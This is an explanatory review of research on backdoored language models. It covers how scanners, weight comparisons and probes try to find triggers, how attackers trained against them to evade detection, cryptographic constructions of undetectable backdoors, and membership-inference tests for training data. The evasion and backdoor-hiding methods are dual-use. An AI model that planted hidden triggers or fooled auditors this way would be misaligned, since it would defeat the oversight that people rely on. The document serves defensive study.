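To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured the curvature of the model's response. Let *B* be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, *θ* its weights and *x* the input. The mixed second derivative ∂²*B*/∂*θ*∂*x* describes how a change in the input alters the effect of the weights on *B*. The team expected a planted trigger to shrink this derivative sharply by routing the computation around the refusal mechanism, and a jailbreak only to lower *B*. In the experiments, most jailbreak-like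 strings did shrink it less than the triggers did. Combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered 42% of the triggers, while gradient search recovered none. But the method ranks candidates from a list, so it cannot recover a trigger that isn't on the list. The paper also defines the cut-off for a suspicious ratio as 0.70 but uses 0.80 in its results, so it is unclear how a defender should set it for a new model.

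Triggers based on meaning were easier to hit in one respect, because related names also worked. When the team trained a Llama model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the payload up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried the names of a few politicians would have noticed. But Hughes and colleagues say a search over tokens would miss the backdoor that disparages one public figure, unless the defender already suspects that person is the target.

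One warning sign appeared without any trigger. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, poisoned models scored up to 10 percentage points above or below a model given the same fine-tuning without the poisons. The ToxScreen defender doesn't have that unpoisoned model for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether poisoning had changed the score.

### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

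A defender who receives a fine-tuned version of a public model can often download the original. If the original is clean, the defender can look for a backdoor in whatever the fine-tuning changed.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference Δ*W*. Then, for each token *k* in the vocabulary, it calculates

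σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖,

where *x*ₖ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the base model. A large σ(*k*) means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the network responds to that token. On its own, this ranking is almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model amplifies much the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for the same token across clean fine-tunes:

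*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

The method repeats this for several early layers and reports the single token with the highest *z*. In one test model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method returned "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for the main tests, where the method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families. If the trigger has three tokens, knowing one of them reduces the number of possibilities from 10¹⁵ to about 3 × 10¹⁰. The defender can start with the obvious completions, or test all the remaining possibilities in about a year at 1,000 prompts a second.

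The defender needs the clean base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for an unrelated task. Khilar tested nothing larger than half a billion parameters, and cites another weight-based detector that did well at 1.5 billion parameters but much worse at 7 billion. An attacker who knew the formula and trained against it defeated the method. The backdoor still worked every time, the model's ordinary answers were as accurate as before, and the method failed to identify the trigger in either of the two designs tested. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so a longer list of suspects would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

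Petrowitsch and colleagues mostly looked for the payload instead of the trigger. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared each backdoored model with the clean original by weights, internal activity on ordinary text and next-token probabilities. They turned each difference into a ranked list of words. If the trigger makes a model bring up whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

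The best method finds the main directions in which the weights changed, then estimates which words the model would be more likely to output if pushed in each direction. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words it listed included a telling one. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this a yardstick for comparing methods, not a detector, because they chose the telling words in advance. An auditor would have to notice a word such as "whale" in the list without being told that it mattered.

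They also tried to evade each method. After training that removed the traces of the backdoor from ordinary prompts, "whale" and related words fell from 1st to 8,582nd place in the comparison of output probabilities but stayed first in the weight comparison. Rearranging the network's internal units, without changing what it computes, dropped the words to 101st in the weight comparison but left them first in the output comparison. No single method withstood both evasions, so the team advises auditors to run more than one type of method.

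For each backdoor, the team also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in the harmless controls. The method shows what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to test whether detecting it leads to harmful behavior.

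Haselhorst and colleagues also need a clean public model, but it doesn't have to be the suspect model's original. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches that of the suspect model. The two models should then match on ordinary inputs and differ where the suspect model does something unusual. One of their backdoors responds to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter still produced a gap between the models about six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor could have spotted the theme without knowing the trigger.

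All eight backdoored models gave a signal, but this kind of signal helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that test prompts could hit by chance. The researchers also chose a few of the 518 groups of test prompts because they were close to a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

Evading Haselhorst and colleagues' method seemed to weaken the backdoor. When they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar on several models. Backdoors that turn the tone negative often survived, but the models mostly failed to learn those that suppress refusals. Khilar's attacker, by contrast, evaded detection with no loss of attack success. Haselhorst and colleagues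 tested one form of evasion on one backdoor, so another form may weaken the backdoor less.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

| Method | What the defender needs besides the weights | Share of poisons in the tests | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Nothing, though the final check has to suit the payload | 50% | 14 billion parameters |
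| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour of concern and a list that includes the trigger | 1–10% | 70 billion |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | The clean base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 12.5% | 0.5 billion |
| Model comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The clean base model | 20–50% | 4 billion |
| Activity matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean public model and varied test prompts | About 5% in their own backdoors | 7–9 billion |

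Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers added by fine-tuning. Poisoned examples made up between 1% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than the 250 poisoned documents made up of the pretraining data in the gibberish backdoor experiment. This difference is one reason to doubt that the results carry over to pretraining, and there are at least two more.

The Microsoft scanner prompts the model with the markers that came just before the poisoned text in the fine-tuning data. A poisoned web page contains no such markers, so the same prompt may not make the model reproduce the page's text. A defender could try other prompts but would have to guess which ones.

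A more basic problem with the comparison methods is that if the backdoor entered during pretraining, the public base model contains it too. Subtracting the base model's weights then removes most of the evidence, along with everything else the two models share. Activity matching could avoid this by using a model from another developer, provided that model does not have the same backdoor.

The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, a trigger of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) measured a 98.9% success rate for the trigger and traced its signal through the model's 32 layers. In the early layers, the model gathers information about the trigger at the last position in the input. The signal then passes through the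 middle layers, and most of its conversion into French happens in the final layer.

The team also trained a simple classifier for each layer, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether it was processing French or English. The probes recognised real French at every layer. With the trigger present, they classified the activity as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the end. But disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout, in a form the probes couldn't detect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that a defence that looks for language-like activity in the middle layers would miss this backdoor.

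These probes were tested under easier conditions than a real defender would face, because the researchers knew that the payload was French and supplied the trigger. In earlier work that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, probes could detect when the fine-tuned *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave, although those probes also need prompts that set off the backdoor. The difference in results might come from pretraining, but the payload and the type of probe also differed.

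Kulumba and colleagues did not test any trigger scanner, so their result doesn't show that one would fail on Gaperon. The three trigger words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and about 70% of the time when fully reversed. This might help a scanner, because a search could hit any of several strings. But scrambling the nine tokens within and between the words mostly stopped the switch. Because the trigger is known, Gaperon would make a good test of whether a scanner developed on fine-tuned models can find a backdoor from pretraining.

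### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan should still lower a defender's estimate of the risk, by an amount that depends on how many attackers can evade the scanner. Suppose that one in every 100 models from some source has a backdoor, and that a scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoored models, as Microsoft's did, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance that a model has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the attackers know how to evade the scanner, the chance falls only to about 0.56%, and if all of them do, it stays at 1%.

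The defender can't tell from the weights which of these cases applies, so the 88% detection rate does not give a bound. Running several scanners helps if the traces they look for are hard to hide all at once. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried their two evasions on separate models, so their results don't show whether an attacker could combine them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection.

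An alarm is much easier to interpret than a clean scan because, if the scanner recovers a trigger, the defender can test it. Suppose again that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 88% of them but also flags 1% of clean models. About half of its alarms would be false, but the defender can check each one in minutes by adding the suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and seeing whether the payload appears.

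## Is there a proof that inspecting a model can fail?

Yes, there is a proof for some kinds of model, if the attacker controls the training run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) from an inspector who can only query it. A second proof covers inspectors who also have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way, and an outsider who can only publish web pages could not use either method.

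### What "undetectable" means

The definition works like a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin and hands the inspector either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the inspector has to say which it is. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, every efficient method *A* satisfies

|Pr[*A* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*A* flags a clean model]| ≤ negl(*n*),

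where *n* measures the size of the problem and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other inverse power of *n*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

This definition covers every efficient detection method, including those not yet invented, whereas a scanner's detection rate describes only one. The definition does not cover an inspector with unlimited computing time or specify how large *n* must be for the protection to apply.

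The backdoors in these theorems are also more flexible than a fixed phrase. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. It can sell this service to applicants while the bank's accuracy tests look normal.

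### An inspector who can only send queries

The first theorem uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier's output for them stays the same. When an input does contain one, the classifier produces whatever output the attacker wants.

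The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, an inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, so a firm that caught an attack in its logs could block that input but could not use it to work out other triggered inputs.

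An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. But the inspector could not produce a working trigger, so a scanner that has to recover the trigger would fail. Further training might not help either. The team proved that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A defender would probably be suspicious of a model that fine-tuning does not change.

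### An inspector who has the weights and the data

The second theorem concerns a method called random Fourier features. The training program fills the network's first layer with random numbers and never adjusts them, and it trains only the last layer. The model's answer to an input *x* is

sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))),

where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and the *w*ᵢ are trained. The attacker runs this procedure faithfully on the real data but draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. A small change to the input that matches the pattern flips the sign of every cosine, and so flips the answer.

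No efficient inspector can tell this model from a clean one, even with the full architecture, weights and training data, if certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding short distances within it. The team proved a similar result for another type of one-layer network, assuming that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

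The lattice assumption came under new scrutiny in late November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its AI models had found. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the algorithm works on problems about "structured" lattices and beats known methods only at enormous sizes. Three companion papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. The 2022 theorem assumes that problems about arbitrary lattices are hard, so the new algorithm does not undermine it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the theorem, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

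Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software and found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one can be used by anyone who learns the attacker's change to the input from one attack, because the change is the same for every input.

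### Why publishing the corpus is not enough

In the second theorem, the training data is genuine, so an auditor who searched it for poisoned examples would find none. The training code could also be standard apart from its source of random numbers. Publishing those numbers afterwards wouldn't help, because the proof still holds when the auditor can see them. The auditor needs to know how the developer chose them.

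Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them jointly. Fixing the random seeds in advance has the same aim. But these remedies suit a client who knows exactly what training to run and only needs someone else's computers. The researchers leave open what to do when the developer also supplies the expertise, as is usual when a firm buys access to a language model.

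### Extensions to other networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to neural networks of any design, but under stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a strong form of this. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

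It also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, since otherwise the scrambled weights would identify the backdoored model. For language models, the attacker also needs a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message in natural-looking text, because text does not allow tiny numerical changes. The construction is theoretical, and the obfuscation it requires is still far too inefficient for practical use.

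Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a limit on how well an inspector can detect a backdoor in certain deep networks, without relying on obfuscation. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn. If that layer compresses *n* inputs into *m* numbers, an inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time. The proof requires that the first layer is random and untrained, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers.

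The backdoor lets the key holder take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under the lattice assumption, nobody without the key can do anything comparable. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the 2022 random-features backdoor gives its owner less power than it seems to, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs at least as effective as the owner's.

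Work from 2026 still lacks a full proof for ordinary trained image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that their backdoored models are hard to tell from copies of the original model with noise added to the weights, but they did not prove this for the original model. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) only conjectured that their backdoors are undetectable.

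| Kind of model | What the attacker controls | What the inspector has | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The finished model | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The run's random numbers | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Any network, if developers normally obfuscate (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The model before release | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
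| Deep network with a random, untrained first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The first layer's random numbers | Weights | No unproved assumption |

### From the theorems to real models

These theorems show that even the most careful inspection can miss a backdoor, but not that inspection fails on any particular commercial model.

In every row of the table, the attacker controls the finished model or the random numbers used to produce it. A dishonest developer has that control, and so does anyone who publishes a doctored model for others to use. An insider might have it, depending on whether they can edit the weights or the training code.

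The white-box proofs also apply only to special networks. Language models start with random weights, but training adjusts them throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-features result a proof of concept and leave open whether a pattern planted in the starting weights could survive such training. None of these theorems shows how to hide a backdoor that makes an ordinary language model write insecure code, but that doesn't mean scanners would find one.

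The query-only theorem carries over more easily to other models because its signature check runs alongside the classifier, so the argument hardly depends on what is inside the classifier. A company that serves a model over the internet could put the check in the software around the model. Customers who see only outputs therefore have little hope of ruling out a backdoor planted by a dishonest provider.

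The theorems show that an attacker could plant a backdoor that evades any efficient scanner. They don't establish what share of real attackers could do this, or would bother to when a cruder backdoor might also go unnoticed. The value of a clean scan depends on that share.

### An attacker who can only publish web pages

An outsider controls neither the weights nor the random numbers, so these proofs don't apply. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences detect statistical traces of poisoning.

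Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on poisoning. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule *V*, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 if not. The attacker labels a sample *S* of inputs according to the rule, and the training procedure produces a model, Train(*S*), that shows the payload on triggers. Anyone can then predict whether *x* is a trigger by computing

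*h*(*x*) = 1 if Train(*S*) shows the payload on *x*, and 0 otherwise.

The training procedure has learned the rule from the sample, so a defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and learn it too. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new inputs both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance.

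This proof gives a defender limited help because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs the weights, the training procedure and a representative set of labelled triggers. A defender who has never seen the backdoor in use may have no such triggers. Kaneko also tried to find such triggers from the poisoned model by giving the payload to an existing trigger-search method. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten.

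The proof also assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels, that is, which response goes with which input. Someone who writes a web page controls all of its text and could in principle tailor the wording to a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic secrecy this way, but the proof does not rule one out. It also does not rule out a poisoned web page planting a backdoor that today's scanners miss.

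### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove backdoors that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this analogy to introduce their removal method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*). This takes three calls to the program, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. That is worse on average than the 15% error rate of a direct call, but the errors now depend on *u*, so the defender can repeat the calculation with new values of *u* and take the majority answer. After 101 attempts, the majority is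 wrong only about 1% of the time. Corrupting the answer to one particular sum doesn't help an attacker, because the defender never asks the program for that sum directly.

The team proved that versions of this idea work for some machine-learning tasks. One version produces a whole clean model when the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. Others correct one answer at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The defender only needs to query the suspect model, and assumes only things about it that testing can check, such as its average accuracy. The other assumptions are about the task.

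A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the added noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, or corrupt all the answers near a chosen input. The 2024 method avoids this by querying inputs that each look like a random draw from normal use.

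Applying this method to a language model would require a rule like *x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) for questions in English, so that the answers to random questions could be combined to answer the original question. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and try to detect the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. The attacker picks a clean function *f* and a distribution of inputs. A trigger *x*\* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a function *f*\* that differs from *f* at *x*\* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with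 the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

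The defender's winning strategy is to predict the suspect function's output on the input in question from samples of the function's outputs. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the actual output. Affecting very few inputs helps a backdoor get past random testing, but it helps the defender here. The backdoor rarely shows up in the samples, so the predictions resemble the clean function's outputs.

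An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender can check how many steps the tree takes to reach its answer and raise an alarm if there are too many, which takes about as long as running the tree once. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can hide the altered answer inside obfuscated code.

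Christiano and colleagues have to assume that the trigger is drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make defence impossible. Real attackers usually choose their triggers. *Oblivious Defense* instead assumes that the attacker can choose the input to corrupt, but not the task or the distribution of normal inputs. For large models, a high VC dimension also limits the guarantee from Christiano and colleagues. If the VC dimension were one billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general strategy behind the guarantee also takes exponential time.

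## Can an outsider work out what a model was trained on?

An outsider can identify only small parts of what a model was trained on. Someone who already has a document can test whether it was in the corpus, but the test usually fails if the text appeared only once in training. A whole collection is easier to detect, and owners who mark their data before publishing it can get almost certain evidence that a developer used it. None of these methods recovers the corpus from the weights, and a defender looking for poison has no document to test.

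### Testing for a single document

Membership inference means trying to tell from a finished model whether a particular record was in its training data. It began as a privacy problem. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested it on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. Their data included hospital discharge records, where simply being in the dataset is sensitive.

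The test's null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without document *x*, and the alternative is that the developer trained it with *x*. The tester calculates a number from the model, usually its loss on *x*, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and rejects the null hypothesis if the number passes some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training documents that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags, and it must be low if the test is used to accuse a developer.

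A low loss on its own means little, because a model predicts clichés well whether or not it trained on that page. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this with reference models. The tester trains many models similar to the suspect, some with *x* in their data and some without, and calculates

Λ(*x*) = *p*_in(ℓ) / *p*_out(ℓ),

where ℓ is the suspect model's loss on *x*, and *p*_in and *p*_out are bell curves fitted to the losses of the reference models trained with and without *x*. If the ratio is 20, the observed loss is 20 times as likely for a model that trained on *x*.

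Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test membership inference, which tries to tell whether a document was in the training data, on language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored it mainly by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random outside one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained in one pass over a typical amount of text, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. Ten passes over the same data raised it to 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model. Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong. For a 140-million-parameter model trained in one pass, 287 of the 1,000 documents ranked most likely to be training data were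 not in it.

LiRA appeared more effective in earlier work on other kinds of model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that its effectiveness has been overstated, especially for models that do not overfit. At extremely low false-positive rates, the documents LiRA flags also change from one run to the next.

### What one exposure leaves behind

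The most precise error rates come from OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and its order. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining with added documents. They first paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, then randomly chose one of each pair to insert. The institute's own run, otherwise identical, showed what the model would have been like without the inserted documents.

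Inserting a previously unseen document into the training data once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to the partner document left out. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gain varied between pairs by more than its average, so a single document's gain is weak evidence of whether the model was trained on it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents, and at 0.1% it caught 0.19%. A version that allows for noise in each document's score caught 8.8% and 2.94% at the same rates, respectively.

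| What the model trained on | What the tester has besides the model | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents seen once, OLMo 2 (Banaei and colleagues) | Nothing | At most 1.6% |
| The same | A model trained on the original data in another order | 3.7%, or 8.1% allowing for noise |
| The same | The otherwise identical run | 3.8%, or 8.8% allowing for noise |
| Scientific papers seen eight times, OLMo 2 (Banaei and colleagues) | The otherwise identical run | 79%, from about 100 pairs |

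Fine-tuning data is much easier to detect. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at the same 1% false-positive rate. Their tester could compare the model with its published version from before fine-tuning.

A test with a 1% false-positive rate can also produce mostly false alarms when few of the tested documents were in the corpus. If one in 500 was, more than 99% of the documents that the 3.8% test flags would be false alarms.

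Training data doesn't seem much easier to detect in larger models. In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. The average for tests that need no labelled examples rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. The better tests averaged 0.86 on collections of maths problems written for training or testing models, and 0.59 on everything else.

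Evidence adds up across the items in a collection. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a tester with the identical run needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the training, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Without that run, a tester needed 14 pairs when using a model trained in a different order, or 87 when using only the checkpoint from before the insertion.

These numbers hold only if the comparison documents are similar in kind to the documents being tested. Scientific papers that neither run had trained on also became about 4% more predictable per token, because the altered run had trained on other papers. That is nearly twice the effect of training on a paper itself. When the team compared 13 such papers with posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

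### Why a positive test is not proof

In a court case or an audit, the tester would have to show that a false accusation is unlikely. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can show this for a commercial model. The quantity in question is

false-positive rate = Pr[the test flags *x* | the model trained without *x*],

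where the probability is over repeated training runs. Measuring it takes models trained on the developer's corpus with only *x* removed. An outsider doesn't have the corpus, doesn't know the training procedure and could not afford the runs.

Testers therefore look for substitutes, such as documents published after the developer stopped collecting data. Those documents mention newer events, which may make them harder for a model to predict regardless of whether it was trained on them. Shi and colleagues found that dropping their careful matching of comparison texts changed the AUC of individual tests by up to 0.42, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

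An author might instead compare how predictable a model finds a published text and its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that the book could equally have been about "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" more predictable, because it would have trained on the reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia articles that followed their publication. The difference in predictability therefore doesn't show that the model trained on the published text itself.

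The OLMo 2 results don't refute this argument. Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives because they had the data, the code and a run without the inserted documents, all of which an outsider lacks. But the argument is about proof, and a defender who is deciding where to look next could still use an uncertain result.

An attacker can also disrupt membership tests by poisoning the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an honest developer who trains on web text, some of which an adversary has altered. The altered text can make a test identify a document as training data when it wasn't, or miss one that was. The paper also proves a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its resistance to such poisoning.

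### Different data, nearly the same weights

Even a perfect reading of the weights might not identify a unique corpus. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights from *w*ₜ to

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η · (1/*b*) Σ ∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ᵢ),

where η is the learning rate, the sum runs over the *b* examples in the batch, and each ∇*L* is the direction that one example pushes the weights. Only the average push matters. Just as 3 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 6, two different batches can produce almost the same step.

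Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call two datasets forgeable if a developer could have reached the same weights with either, up to a small error at each step. They had in mind a developer who must delete someone's data. Instead of retraining, the developer could keep the model and produce a false log in which other examples replace that person's at every step. A checker who recalculates the steps must tolerate some error, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and a good forgery would stay within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a full log of the run cannot formally prove that a given example was absent.

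Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used such logs to deny correct findings that an example was in the training data. They produced denials they considered valid for at least 98.8% of the training examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. The method failed for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data.

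Researchers disagree about whether these forgeries would fool a careful checker. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the rounding differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a checker who allows only differences close to the honest ones would catch them. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding valid replacement data with exactly the same effect may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also suggests that forgery is difficult, showing that the data points that would give nearly the same single update form a very small set. It does not settle whether a forger could deviate at one step and correct for it later.

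The criticism strengthens the case for relying on a training log more than the case for relying on the final weights. A checker can catch a bad forgery only by repeating individual training steps, which requires the checkpoints and the batches. An outsider with only the final weights cannot do this, so they cannot rule out that a different corpus would have produced the same weights. The failure of forgery on outliers may help against poisoning, since gibberish poisons are unlike ordinary text and may be hard to replace with innocent data. It would help less against poisons that resemble ordinary web pages.

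### Marking data in advance

Data owners can avoid the problem of false positives if they act before the developer collects the data. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later compare how well the model predicts that number with how well it predicts each alternative. Zhang, Das and colleagues show that if the model never trained on the article, the real number has at most a *k*/*N* chance of ranking among the top *k* of *N* possible numbers. The calculation requires no knowledge of the corpus, because it relies only on the owner having chosen the number at random. The number must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

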